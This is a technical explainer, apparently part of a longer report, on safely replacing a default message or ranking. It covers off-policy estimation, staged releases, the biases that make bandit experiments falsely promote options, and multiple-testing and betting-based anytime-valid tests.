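With noisier clicks, SEA never switched from the baseline on either Istella-s or MSLR-WEB10K. This avoided a loss on Istella-s but missed an improvement of about 0.085 per query on MSLR-WEB10K. With less noise, its final performance was close to that of the unrestricted ranking method, and it often learned better policies than a method that used only the baseline's log. On MSLR-WEB10K with exact clicks, it reached an NDCG of 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the log-only method.

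Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version that compared the plain estimates without the confidence bounds. It was just as safe in practice and often faster. But they had deliberately used weak baselines, trained on 1% of the available labels for classification and 0.1% for retrieval, so almost anything the algorithm learned was an improvement. With a strong human-written default, the bounds may still be needed, because most new policies would be worse and choosing one whose estimate was too high by chance would do more damage.

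### Rankings and the click model

Weighting whole rankings works badly because there are so many possible orders. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million, so the log may not contain the one a new policy would show. Counterfactual ranking methods therefore weight each click by the inverse of the document's exposure, which is the probability that a user looks at it. If one user in nine looks at the third position, a click there counts as nine. This requires a click model, which is a set of assumptions about how position affects clicks.

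Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a doctoral thesis, collects several methods that build safety into the training itself. SEA chooses between two finished policies, whereas Gupta's first method trains a ranking policy to maximise its estimated clicks minus a penalty of

√((Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D).

N is the number of logged interactions, and Z is the total exposure that a list gives to its documents. D measures how differently the new policy and the production policy distribute exposure, and equals 1 when they distribute it identically. The penalty halves when there is four times as much data. With few interactions, it keeps the new ranking close to the existing one, so a document with one click moves up slightly, whereas training without the penalty would put it at the top.

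In simulations on three public search datasets, the production policy was trained on 3% of the labelled queries. The penalised method matched the production policy after about 125, 350 and 400 interactions, while the usual weighting method needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. With plenty of data, both methods reached the same quality. The penalised method still did worse than the production policy at the very beginning, which Gupta attributes to having to estimate that policy's behaviour from the log.

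The guarantee depends on the click model. Gupta tested a later version of the method on simulated users who clicked mostly on irrelevant documents, the opposite of the model's predictions. As data accumulated, the policy became less safe and its performance collapsed, because the penalty shrank while the estimates remained wrong.

Gupta's alternative, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), limits the reward that training can gain by moving a document. In one setting, training gains nothing more by moving the eighth-place document above sixth, or the fourth-place document above third. The limit doesn't depend on how users behave. With the same contrary users, the largest drops in performance were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets. The strictest setting prevented any drop after about 400 queries, but only because it prevented any change to the ranking. Gupta suggests loosening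 the limits as data accumulate, which allows more improvement but gradually removes the protection against a wrong click model.

### When the log contains only the default

These estimates require an old policy that varied its choices. If an operator has sent the same human-written reminder to everyone, that reminder has a propensity of 1 and every other message has a propensity of 0, so the log contains no reactions to any other message. The formula then gives a new candidate an estimated response rate of zero, no matter how many users are in the log. A better estimator can't solve this without further assumptions.

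The formula can still evaluate a policy that sends a new candidate to a small share of users. If the policy sends the reminder to 96% of users and a new message to the rest, its estimated rate is 9.6%, all of it from the reminder. An operator with a tolerance of 5% could release this policy, as long as the margin is less than 0.1 points. But the calculation assigns the new message a rate of zero, as Conservative UCB does with an unknown candidate.

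The operator could assume, as the linear models do, that messages with similar features get similar rewards. A prediction model trained on the log can then score a text that no user has seen. Its predictions may be poor, as they were for the email that the ranking model in the Meta experiment rated highest. A recent log also doesn't yet contain delayed outcomes, which causes further errors.

Kiyohara and colleagues tested how well such checks detect bad policies. They built a simulator from MovieLens ratings in which the old policy could recommend 800 films and another 200 were new. They trained 210 policies with each of two learning methods and estimated each policy's value from 50,000 logged recommendations. The check approved a policy if its estimate was higher than the old policy's average reward. Doubly robust estimation, one of the three estimators tested, starts from the prediction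 model and uses weighted data to correct the model's errors.

| Estimator | Bad policies approved | Good policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction model alone | 100% and 100% | 0% and 4% |
| Propensity weighting | 10% and 32% | 78% and 42% |
| Doubly robust | 72% and 47% | 19% and 21% |

*Each cell gives the results for the two learning methods.*

The prediction model approved every bad policy. When the old policy was good, the model rated the new films about as highly as the ones that policy recommended, although they were worse. The doubly robust estimator also relies on the model's predictions for new films, because it has no data to correct them. Propensity weighting approved fewer bad policies, but it rejected many good ones because it assigned no value to new films. None of these checks subtracted a margin for uncertainty. Subtracting one would have reduced the approvals but not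 supplied the missing data.

### Releasing new items in stages

Kiyohara and colleagues propose two methods that don't rely on predictions for safety. One of them, Safe OPG (safe off-policy policy gradient), uses half of the log for training and the other half to compute a lower bound on the policy's value. If the bound is below the required level, a penalty increases and pulls the policy towards choices that earned rewards in the log. Otherwise the penalty decreases. Training uses a prediction model to look for good choices, but the safety check doesn't. The two halves aren't strictly independent, because the check adjusts the penalty during training, though it passes only one number to training at each step.

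Safe OPG stayed within a 5% tolerance in all 210 simulated runs on the film data. It also rarely recommended a new film, even when the old policy was worse than random choice.

The other method, DEPSUE, releases a series of policies and lets later ones use what earlier ones have earned. If C is the required average reward, the k-th policy must satisfy

(lower bound on its reward) + (sum of the average rewards in earlier releases) > k × C.

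Suppose C is 9.5% and the first release achieved 10.5%. The lower bound for the second release then has to exceed only 8.5%. This is the cumulative constraint applied to a few releases instead of to a decision for each user, and the surplus serves as the exploration budget. Each release also adds reactions to new items to the log, so the next check no longer has to treat those items as worthless. The formula uses plain averages for the earlier releases without allowing for sampling error, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

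A further test used documents from the Wiki10-31K dataset. For each document, the system had to pick a suitable label from a set of 10,000 labels, of which 2,000 were new. The experimenters compared DEPSUE with a simple rule that followed the baseline 95% of the time and otherwise picked a new label at random. Rewards are relative to the baseline's, and each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Method | Weak baseline: reward | Weak baseline: new labels | Strong baseline: reward | Strong baseline: new labels |
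|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model, no safety check | 84% | 16.7% | 56% | 13.1% |
| Random new label 5% of the time | 99% | 5.0% | 98% | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one release | 109% | 9.1% | 104% | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five releases | 103% | 10.8% | 97% | 2.4% |

With a weak baseline, DEPSUE gave higher rewards than the simple rule and tried about twice as many new labels. With a strong baseline, DEPSUE with five releases tried only half as many new labels as the simple rule and gave slightly lower rewards. It also violated the tolerance in two of the 30 runs, while the simple rule never did. The pattern was similar in the film simulations. When the old policy chose among its films at random, new films made up at least a tenth of DEPSUE's recommendations in 29 of 30 runs with five releases. When the old policy was close to optimal, new films didn't reach that share in any run.

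A strong baseline leaves little surplus for DEPSUE to use. These results favour showing new candidates to a small random share of users when an operator already has a good human-written message. This limits the loss to a known maximum and produces the propensities that every method in this section requires. DEPSUE would be more useful where the default is poor or where past recommendations already vary a lot.

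### Starting by copying the default

A new recommender can avoid poor early choices by first learning to copy the existing system. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the existing system in cases where it earned a high reward. This is ordinary supervised learning, and developers can check the model on data held back from training.

A model that only matches the existing system is still useful because it scores every option. The support bot's original rules returned a single best answer, so random exploration chose among the other answers with equal probability. Its developers ranked the answers by a rough score and showed the more plausible ones more often, which made the offline estimates much more precise. They also kept new policies close to the one that produced the log. This increased the effective sample size up to fivefold, with little effect on average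 reward.

Microsoft built a form of imitation into Personalizer, a cloud service that chose what an app should show each user. In "apprentice mode", the service always returned the app's own default choice, so users noticed no difference. In the background, it learned to predict that choice and compared the rewards it would have earned with those the app received. In the documentation, Microsoft advises switching to live decisions once the service matches the app's existing logic 60% to 80% of the time, but its training page *Configure learning behavior* gives a range of 75% to 85%.

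Either threshold may be too low for a strong default. Suppose the default choices get a 10% response rate and the alternatives the service picks average 8.6%. If the service matches the default 60% of the time, the overall rate is 9.44%, below the 9.5% minimum that a 5% tolerance allows. At 80% it is 9.72%. The service might do better if it has learned which alternatives are good, but it can't learn that in apprentice mode. Microsoft acknowledges that the mode doesn't explore, can never exceed the baseline's performance and doesn't measure how much the service could improve on the baseline.

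The documentation also warns that apprentice mode may not suit content chosen by editors. Editors use outside knowledge that may be missing from the features, so the service may be unable to predict their choices. Microsoft suggests asking editors what influences them and adding those factors as features, or testing the service live. If the default is instead a single message for everyone, a model can copy it perfectly at once without learning anything about the alternatives.

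Personalizer has probably stopped running. Microsoft stopped allowing new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service to retire on 1 October 2026. It recommended an open-source replacement called learning-loop.

The support bot's developers used other safeguards besides imitation and offline estimates. For one feature, the system could fall back on six fixed suggestions chosen by editors when the model's confidence was too low. When a rule change made new options available, the developers recommended capping the probability of showing them until the log contained enough reactions to them. They also recommended releasing the first learned policy in an ordinary A/B test, to check its offline estimate against results from real users, before testing a version that updates itself.

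## Why a bandit's apparent winner may be no better than the baseline

It is risky for an operator to skip the A/B test that the support bot's developers recommended and promote whichever option the bandit ends up favouring. A bandit's data can make two equal options look different because the bandit collects it to earn responses. Applying an ordinary statistical test to the same data doesn't remove the problem.

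### What counts as a false promotion

Let μ₁ be the candidate's true response rate and μ₀ the default's. The operator chooses a margin m and wants to promote the candidate only if μ₁ − μ₀ > m. A promotion is false if μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ m. Because this depends on the true rates, a promotion can be false even if the candidate did much better than the default during the experiment.

With m set to zero, two different mistakes count as false promotions. Promoting one of the 8% candidates in the running example loses 20 responses for every 1,000 users. Promoting one of the four candidates that equal the default loses no responses, but it discards a text that people had read, approved and perhaps used for years. The operator also has to learn the new default's rate from scratch, whereas the old default had a long record.

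A tie between a new message and the default can matter when only the default has been reviewed, because a response rate doesn't measure most of what the reviewers checked. *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy* (Scott, 2015) argues that the cost of an online experiment is mainly opportunity cost, meaning what the operator gives up by not showing something better. By that standard, choosing wrongly between two equal messages loses nothing, which is reasonable if both have been through the same review.

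A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the operator gives up only if the data would be unlikely under it. The choice of null hypothesis decides which mistakes the test's error level applies to:

- If the null is "no better than the default" (m = 0), the test limits the promotion of ties as well as of worse candidates. This protects the vetted text.
- If the null is "worse than the default by half a percentage point or more" (m = −0.5 points), the test protects responses, up to the loss that a 5% tolerance allows. It lets ties through, along with candidates that are slightly worse.
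- If the null is "better by one point at most" (m = 1 point), the candidate has to improve on the default by enough to justify the trouble of reviewing and adopting a new text.

Losses can accumulate when an operator applies a negative margin repeatedly. If each new default may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, four promotions could lower the response rate from 10% to 8% without breaking the rule. The operator can prevent this by always comparing candidates with the original human-written message.

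When people have written and checked the default carefully, the right null hypothesis seems to be that the new message is no better. The negative margin suits an operator who has another reason to switch, such as the new message being shorter or easier to translate.

### How many users one comparison takes

Suppose the operator shows the candidate and the default to equal numbers of randomly chosen users and tests once, at the end. The usual formula for the number of showings each message needs is

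n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [μ₁(1 − μ₁) + μ₀(1 − μ₀)] / (μ₁ − μ₀ − m)².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% error level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, the chance that the test detects a difference of the assumed size. For a 12% candidate and a 10% default with m = 0, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,000 showings of each message, and this number rises quickly as the gap shrinks.

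| Candidate's true rate | Showings of each message |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3,000 |
| 11% | 11,600 |
| 10.5% | 45,500 |
| 10.1% | 1.1 million |

An operator who assumes the default's rate is exactly 10% needs only about 1,500 showings of the 12% candidate and none of the default. But this works only if the default's rate hasn't changed. Otherwise, a busy season could make a candidate look better than it is.

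The choice of margin has a similar effect on the size of the test.

| What the test must establish | Showings of each message to detect the 12% candidate | Chance that a 10% candidate passes the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 points worse | 1,900 | 13% |
| Better | 3,000 | 5% |
| More than 1 point better | 12,100 | Almost none |

In the test with 3,000 showings each, an 8% candidate would pass about once in 150,000 tries, while a candidate equal to the default would pass once in 20. Almost all candidates falsely promoted by a properly run test are therefore equal to the default, and most research on false positives in bandits studies equally good options.

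### How a bandit distorts the comparison

A bandit breaks the conditions behind these figures in several ways. The simplest is that it doesn't split users equally. Suppose 6,000 users see the two messages, but the bandit shows the 12% candidate to most of them and the default to only 300. The power of the test falls from 80% to about 30%, because 300 users give only a rough estimate of the default's rate. An unequal split fixed in advance would reduce power in the same way, but it wouldn't create extra false positives.

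These errors arise because the number of users who see each message depends on earlier results. Suppose an algorithm shows 100 users a message that each has a 10% chance of responding to. If fewer than 10 respond, it drops the message. Otherwise it shows the message to another 900. The message is dropped 45% of the time, with an average recorded rate of 7.4% that no later data correct. When the message is kept, the extra data bring its average recorded rate down to about 10.2%. The average over both outcomes is 8.9%, below the true rate of 10%.

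Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this bias:

expected observed average − true average = −Cov(observed average, n) / E[n],

where n is the number of times the algorithm shows the option. In the example, the covariance is about 6.3 and the expected number of showings is 594, so the bias is −1.1 points. Upper-confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling both show an option more often when its results are good, which makes the covariance positive and pushes the average down. If the default is the message with the unlucky start, its low recorded rate makes an equal candidate look like an improvement.

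In practice, bandits rarely drop an option completely, but they can give it very little traffic for a long time. The review site Yelp uses bandits to choose photos for advertisements. *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (Ma, 2022) shows one in which the leading photo's 80% interval separated from the others on the seventh day. The other photos then got only about 1% to 5% of the traffic, though their click rates were still quite uncertain.

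#### Why more data doesn't settle a tie

One might expect a tie to sort itself out as data accumulate, but under Thompson sampling it doesn't. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain why with two equal options whose rewards have normally distributed noise. After t users, the chance that the next user gets option 1 is

Φ(√(n₂/t) × W₁ − √(n₁/t) × W₂),

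where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of showings, and W₁ and W₂ are the errors in the two averages, measured in standard errors. Suppose each option has had half the users, option 1 has been lucky by one standard error and option 2 unlucky by one. The next user gets option 1 with a probability of 92%, whether t is 1,000 or a million. The errors themselves shrink as data accumulate, but the standard errors shrink just as fast, so W₁ and W₂ stay about the same size.

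Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved that if one option is best, the number of times the algorithm shows each option becomes predictable in the long run, and the usual normal approximation holds for each option's average. If several options tie for best, each one's share of traffic remains random however long the bandit runs, and the errors in their averages don't follow a normal distribution. Tests that assume normal errors are therefore unreliable in a tie, which is when the operator most needs them to prevent a false promotion.

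#### Changing conditions, repeated checks and picking the winner

Further errors arise when response rates and the split between messages both change over time. In the following example, the candidate is one percentage point worse than the default in both weeks.

| | Default: users | Default: response rate | Candidate: users | Candidate: response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 9,000 | 8% | 1,000 | 7% |
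| Busy week | 5,000 | 14% | 5,000 | 13% |
| Both weeks | 14,000 | 10.1% | 6,000 | 12.0% |

The totals make the candidate look almost two points better because it got most of its users in the busy week. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference* (2022) describes a bandit that sent all its traffic to one option based on such totals, although that option did worse in daily comparisons.

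The operator can also introduce errors. An operator who checks the results ten times at evenly spaced points, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally effective messages. Anytime-valid tests are designed to prevent this. Stopping when an option looks good also inflates its estimated success rate. In an extreme case described by Shin and colleagues, the operator stops at an option's first success. If the option's true success rate is 10%, its observed rate at that point averages 25.6%.

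Picking the option with the highest average has a similar effect. If twenty messages all have a true response rate of 10% and each is shown 250 times, the highest observed rate among them will be nearly 14% on average. If an operator promotes that message, its response rate will fall back to about 10%.

Adaptive sampling pushes an option's average down, while stopping at a favorable time and picking the winner push it up. Shin and colleagues warn that earlier proofs of the downward bias could falsely reassure practitioners, because those proofs apply to an option and a time fixed in advance. They prove that when lil'UCB, an algorithm designed to find the best option, selects a winner, that option's average is on balance biased upward.

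### How large the error is

*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) reports results from using Thompson sampling in three university courses. In one course, the algorithm chose whether to give students only the answer to a problem, a hint, or a worked solution, and learned from their ratings. It gave 60 of 68 students the worked solution and only two the bare answer. By the end, nearly everyone was getting the worked solution, but the difference between it and the bare answer was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The researchers had counted each rating ten times, which made the algorithm settle on one option unusually quickly.

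They then simulated two options with yes-or-no rewards. Each experiment had 785 participants, enough for a test on equal groups to detect a difference between reward rates of 55% and 45% about 80% of the time. They ran 5,000 experiments for each combination of method and true rates and analyzed each with the Wald test, which divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error. Epsilon-greedy, the third method in the table, assigned 10% of participants at random and gave the rest whichever option was ahead.

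| Method | False positives when both options are at 50% | Power when the options are at 55% and 45% | Average reward at 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random assignment | 5.0% | 81.2% | 0.500 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.4% | 56.2% | 0.536 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 6.3% | 39.2% | 0.532 |

Thompson sampling earned about 28 more successes per experiment than random assignment, but it more than doubled the rates of both false positives and false negatives. When the two options were equally good, their observed success rates differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points under Thompson sampling, compared with 2.8 under random assignment. Half of the false positives would favour the default, so the chance of wrongly replacing it is about 6.7%, instead of the intended 2.5%.

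The bandit's assignment probabilities were no better as evidence. Thompson sampling ended up assigning one option with a probability of at least 90% in a third of the experiments when the options were equal, and in 87% when they differed by ten points. A split this lopsided is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely with a large real difference as with none. If giving a candidate most of the traffic counts as promotion, a bandit can falsely promote one without anyone running a test.

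#### eBay's replays of real experiments

Zhang and Yuan (2023), in *Practical Batch Bayesian Sampling Algorithms for Online Adaptive Traffic Experimentation*, also report that when eBay ran bandits on equivalent versions of its pages, Thompson sampling declared a winner much more often than an A/B test did. To measure this, they took ten past eBay experiments with seven versions each and replayed them 100,000 times, drawing rewards at random from the recorded data. Five experiments had a clear best version, and in the other five, two or three versions were probably tied for best. Declaring any of the tied versions the winner counted as a false positive, and the target false positive rate was 10%.

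| Method | False positives | Power | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 12.8% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 26.5% | 87.5% | 28.2% |
| Thompson sampling, reweighted batches | 10.4% | 71.3% | 31.8% |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 17.5% | 97.6% | 51.4% |
| Top-two, reweighted batches | 12.6% | 97.8% | 53.5% |

Regret here seems to be the share of users who did not get the best version, since an equal split among seven versions gives 6/7, or 85.7%. Top-two Thompson sampling sends more traffic to the leader's strongest challengers to identify the best version sooner.

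Unlike in the classroom simulations, Thompson sampling had more power than an equal split. With seven versions, abandoning the clearly inferior ones leaves many more users to test the others. The false positive rates are uncertain, because Zhang and Yuan treated versions as tied if the original A/B tests had found no significant difference between them. Some of those versions may have differed slightly, which could help explain why even an equal split exceeded the target rate. But that wouldn't explain why Thompson sampling's false positive rate was twice that of the equal split on the same experiments.

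#### Why Yahoo's figure is so low

An older result from Yahoo looks much more reassuring. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, tested Thompson sampling on alternative headlines that editors had written for articles on Yahoo's front page. Once its traffic split was stable, the algorithm failed to give most of the traffic to the best headline for 0.75% of articles, a rate they called false convergence. Yahoo's existing method, which split traffic equally for an hour and then showed the winner to everyone, picked the best headline about 97% of the time. The bandit got 3.69% more clicks in total than that method.

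The low rate comes partly from very heavy traffic, which lets the algorithm recover quickly. In a stress test that began by sending about 90% of users to the worst headline, the best one took the lead within 33 minutes for 80% of articles. But the researchers also simulated the clicks, treating each headline's observed first-hour click rate as its true rate. Two observed rates are almost never identical, so the simulation contained practically no ties. The simulated rates also stayed constant, whereas the real click rates of winning headlines differed by 12% on average between the first hour and later. The study therefore shows that a bandit with a lot of traffic usually finds the best of several different headlines, but it provides little information about how often a bandit would replace a default with something equally good.

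#### What newer studies add

*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) confirms the inflated error rates. It found that Thompson sampling and two other bandit methods exceeded a 2.5% error level in comparisons with a control group. Giving the hypothesis of no difference its own prior probability only partly reduced the excess.

Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, calculated how long an experiment must run once the statistical test is corrected. They modelled the experiment on a real study in which psychologists gave students one of six versions of a message about stress before an exam. The goal was to detect a 2.5-point difference in exam scores from a control version, with 80% power at a 5% error level.

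| Design | Participants needed | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random assignment | 906 | 81.00 |
| Thompson sampling, ordinary test | 2,767 (actual error rate 7.2%) | not given |
| Thompson sampling, corrected test | 4,186 | 82.51 |
| 30% random assignment, otherwise Thompson sampling, corrected test | 1,338 | 81.85 |

The correction simulates the same bandit many times on identical options and sets the significance threshold so that only 5% of the simulations exceed it. When Williams and colleagues tried this earlier, the threshold rose from 1.96 to about 2.6 standard errors, which brought false positives down to 4.5% but also cut power from 56% to 17%. Li and colleagues prove that a likelihood-ratio test corrected in this way is the most powerful test possible for the data the bandit has collected, provided that both hypotheses completely specify the options' reward distributions.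 Better analysis can't supply evidence the bandit never gathered, so the remaining way to gain power is to collect the data differently.

Their null hypothesis also fits the running example poorly, because it assumes all options are identical. An operator with fifteen weak candidates knows they differ and only wants to know whether one particular candidate is better than the default. Simulating twenty-one identical messages would give the wrong threshold for that question.

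### What the remedies cost

#### Guaranteed traffic for the default

The most direct remedy is to guarantee the default a minimum share of users. Suppose the operator compares only the default and the 12% candidate, keeps the default's share fixed, and runs the test until it has 80% power.

| Default's share | Total users | Showings of the default | Responses lost by not showing the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
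| 50% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 10% | 15,700 | 1,570 | 31 |
| 1% | 141,000 | 1,410 | 28 |

Giving the default a small share of users makes the test take longer but doesn't lose responses, as long as the candidate really is better. If the candidate's rate is 8% instead, giving it 90% of 15,700 users loses about 280 responses compared with the default. It is therefore safer to start by showing most users the default, as the conservative algorithms do, but these algorithms show the candidates too rarely. In the running example, Conservative UCB showed each candidate about 250 times in the first 100,000 users, while a test with 80% power needs about 1,700 showings even though the default's rate is well known by then.

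Guaranteeing each option a minimum share of traffic doesn't make the ordinary test valid if the bandit still adapts the rest. eBay's system gave every version at least 1% of users, and Thompson sampling still produced 26.5% false positives. The epsilon-greedy method in the classroom simulations guaranteed each option 5% and came close to the intended error rate, but it had very low power. Li and colleagues' design, with a 30% random share, worked much better. It required 432 more participants than equal assignment but raised the expected average score by 0.85 points.

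An alternative is to reserve some users for a fixed random comparison and leave the bandit free with everyone else. An ordinary test on the reserved group alone is then valid. If that group is 10% of users, split equally between candidate and default, it takes 60,000 users to get 3,000 showings of each message. If the two response rates differ by two percentage points, the 3,000 showings of the worse message lose 60 responses.

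#### Changing the bandit or reweighting its data

Yan and Zhong change the algorithm so that it reacts less to luck. They either multiply the variance of Thompson sampling's random draws by a factor that grows slowly with the number of users, or add a bonus for options with few showings. Tied options then end up with equal shares of the traffic, and the ordinary test becomes valid in the long run. In the earlier example of two equal options, multiplying the variance by 12 lowers the lucky option's chance of being picked from 92% to 66%.

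In simulations with six options, three of them tied for best, such a factor brought the coverage of 95% confidence intervals close to 95%. For 100,000 users, the formula gives a factor of about 12. In theory, the algorithm would then show each inferior option about nine times as often as before, although regret increased more moderately in the simulations. With fifteen weak candidates, this could still mean showing many users inferior recommendations.

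Reweighting corrects the data after the bandit has collected it, so it doesn't directly affect users. Williams and colleagues tried inverse propensity weighting, as in off-policy evaluation. When both options were equally good, this reduced the bias in each average from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.3 or less. But the false positive rate fell only from 13.4% to 11.0%, and power dropped from 56% to 36%. The bias had affected both options about equally, so removing it hardly changed the average difference between them, while the weights made the estimates noisier.

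eBay's version did better. It works with batches of users, during which the split between versions stays fixed, and weights each batch's average by the square root of its number of showings instead of the number itself. A batch with 10,000 showings then counts ten times as much as one with 100, rather than a hundred times. This cut Thompson sampling's false positives from 26.5% to 10.4%, while power fell from 87.5% to 71.3% and regret rose from 28.2% to 31.8%. Zhang and Yuan also tried making the algorithm less certain of its estimates, but the right adjustment depends on how many versions are tied, which nobody knows in advance. Han's method for calculating valid intervals has the same difficulty.

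#### A fresh confirmatory test

The operator can also let the bandit choose a winner and then test that candidate against the default on new users, with an equal split and a single analysis at the end. The bandit's biases don't carry over, because the test uses none of its data. Both messages run during the same period, so a busy week affects them equally. Groups of 3,000 users each are enough to test the 12% candidate.

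The operator who tried twenty candidates on 1,000 users and promoted the one with the highest observed rate for the remaining 99,000 could have run a confirmatory test first. If the apparent winner is really an 8% message, testing it loses 60 responses and almost certainly leads to its rejection, whereas promoting it immediately loses 1,980. If it is really a 12% message, the test delays its use for 3,000 users, which loses 60 responses, and has a 20% chance of missing the improvement, which loses another 1,860. Testing a good candidate therefore loses about 430 responses on average, mostly from wrongly rejecting it. If these are the only two possibilities, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance that the apparent winner is an 8% message exceeds about 18%. After only 50 showings per candidate, that chance is surely higher.

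Even a clean test slightly exaggerates the gain of the candidates that pass it. When the 12% candidate passes, it appears 2.3 points better than the default on average, compared with its true gain of 2.0. A candidate that is only as good as the default but passes by luck appears about 1.6 points better.

Confirmation is more complicated when the candidate is itself a bandit that chooses among new messages. Yelp had this problem when it compared two ways of selecting photos for its bandits. In Ma's illustration, the best new photo has a true click rate of 2.0%, compared with 1.5% for the best old one. But the established bandit has already found its best photo while the new one is still exploring, so the first day's click rate is 0.9% for the new group and 1.3% for the old. Waiting until each bandit has settled down doesn't fully solve this, because the bandits that settle early tend to belong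 to advertisers with more traffic, and they may differ from the rest.

Yelp can reduce that bias by matching similar advertisers in pairs and keeping only the pairs in which both bandits have settled, but Ma describes this as complicated and time-consuming. Yelp therefore runs an ordinary experiment first, leaves out the early period, and adopts the new method if the result is positive. Ma treats a positive result as true because the remaining bias works against the new method. Chance can still produce a false positive, at the error rate the test allows.

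## Limiting false promotions over many candidates and repeated looks

That error rate applies to a single comparison, analysed once. An operator whose language model writes new reminders every month makes many comparisons and probably checks the results every day. Each extra comparison or check is another chance for a message that is no better than the default to pass.

### Errors per decision and per series

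Suppose the operator runs the earlier test, with 3,000 showings of each message, on all twenty candidates in the running example and starts using every one that passes. The 12% candidate has an 80% chance of passing, and each of the four 10% candidates has a 5% chance. The 8% candidates almost never pass.

The error rate per decision is 5%, as intended. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false promotion in the series, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, if the tests are independent. It is about 14% if all four tests share one group of 3,000 default users. A default group that scores low by chance makes all four tied candidates look better at once, so false promotions cluster more, but their average number is still 0.2.

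On average, the operator promotes 0.8 real improvements and 0.2 ties, so about a fifth of expected promotions are false. The false discovery rate is the share of promotions in a series that are false, averaged over many series, with a series without promotions counted as zero. It is about 11% for a series of twenty candidates, because most series contain no false promotion, and approaches 20% as the series gets longer. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false promotion, keeps rising with the length of the series. With 100 candidates in the same proportions, twenty are ties and the rate is 64%.

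The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate. It divides the error level by the number of tests, so with twenty candidates, a 5% level becomes 0.25% per test. The chance of any false promotion is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Here it is about 1%, because only four candidates are ties. The power to detect the 12% candidate falls from 80% to 37%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 6,500 showings of each message instead of 3,000.

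An operator who keeps adding candidates doesn't know the total number of tests to divide δ by. One solution is to give the j-th test a significance level of 6δ/(π²j²), since these levels total at most δ however many tests are run. With δ = 5%, these levels affect the 12% candidate as follows.

| Position in the series | Error level | Power with 3,000 showings of each message | Showings of each message for 80% power |
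|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 73% | 3,600 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 17% | 8,900 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 2% | 14,100 |

If every test has a fixed length, the operator will soon stop finding improvements. Longer tests solve this. The significance level falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first test and the hundredth, but the test only needs to become about four times as long.

### Testing by betting

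These levels still assume that the operator analyses each test only once. Anytime-valid tests remove that restriction, and the easiest way to understand them is as a series of bets. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a simple version to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt. Adapted to reminders, it works like this:

1. The operator takes two new users and sends one of them the default and the other the candidate, at random.
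2. If both respond or neither does, the pair is ignored.
3. Otherwise, the operator bets a fraction λ of an imaginary wealth, which starts at 1, that the response came from the user who got the candidate. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if this is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
4. The operator promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an error level of 5%.

A run with λ = 0.5 might look like this, counting only the informative pairs.

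| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

If the candidate is no better than the default, it wins at most half of the informative pairs. Each bet is then fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth over all possible runs can't exceed 1 under any stopping rule. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, an operator who stopped there would have an average wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, because wealth in the other runs is never negative. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds even if the operator checks after every pair, stops early or extends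 a test that looks promising.

This kind of wealth is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

The size of the bet strongly affects the test's power but not its error guarantee. The 12% candidate wins only about 55% of informative pairs. An operator who bets half the wealth each time will usually see it shrink, because a loss halves it and a win adds only 50%. With λ = 0.1, the wealth typically grows by about 0.5% per informative pair, and the candidate passes after about 3,000 pairs on average. Half of these tests end within 2,300 pairs, but promoting the candidate 80% of the time takes about 4,300 pairs, compared with 3,000 for a fixed-length test, because the operator is free to check the results at any time.

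The operator can also drop a candidate at any time, since giving up early can't cause a false promotion. Suppose the operator drops a candidate when its wealth falls to 0.1. With λ = 0.1, an 8% candidate reaches that level after about 830 pairs on average, which loses 17 responses instead of the 60 a fixed test would lose. The chance of wrongly dropping the 12% candidate is at most 10%. Testing all twenty candidates this way takes about 50,000 users, while twenty separate fixed tests would take 120,000.

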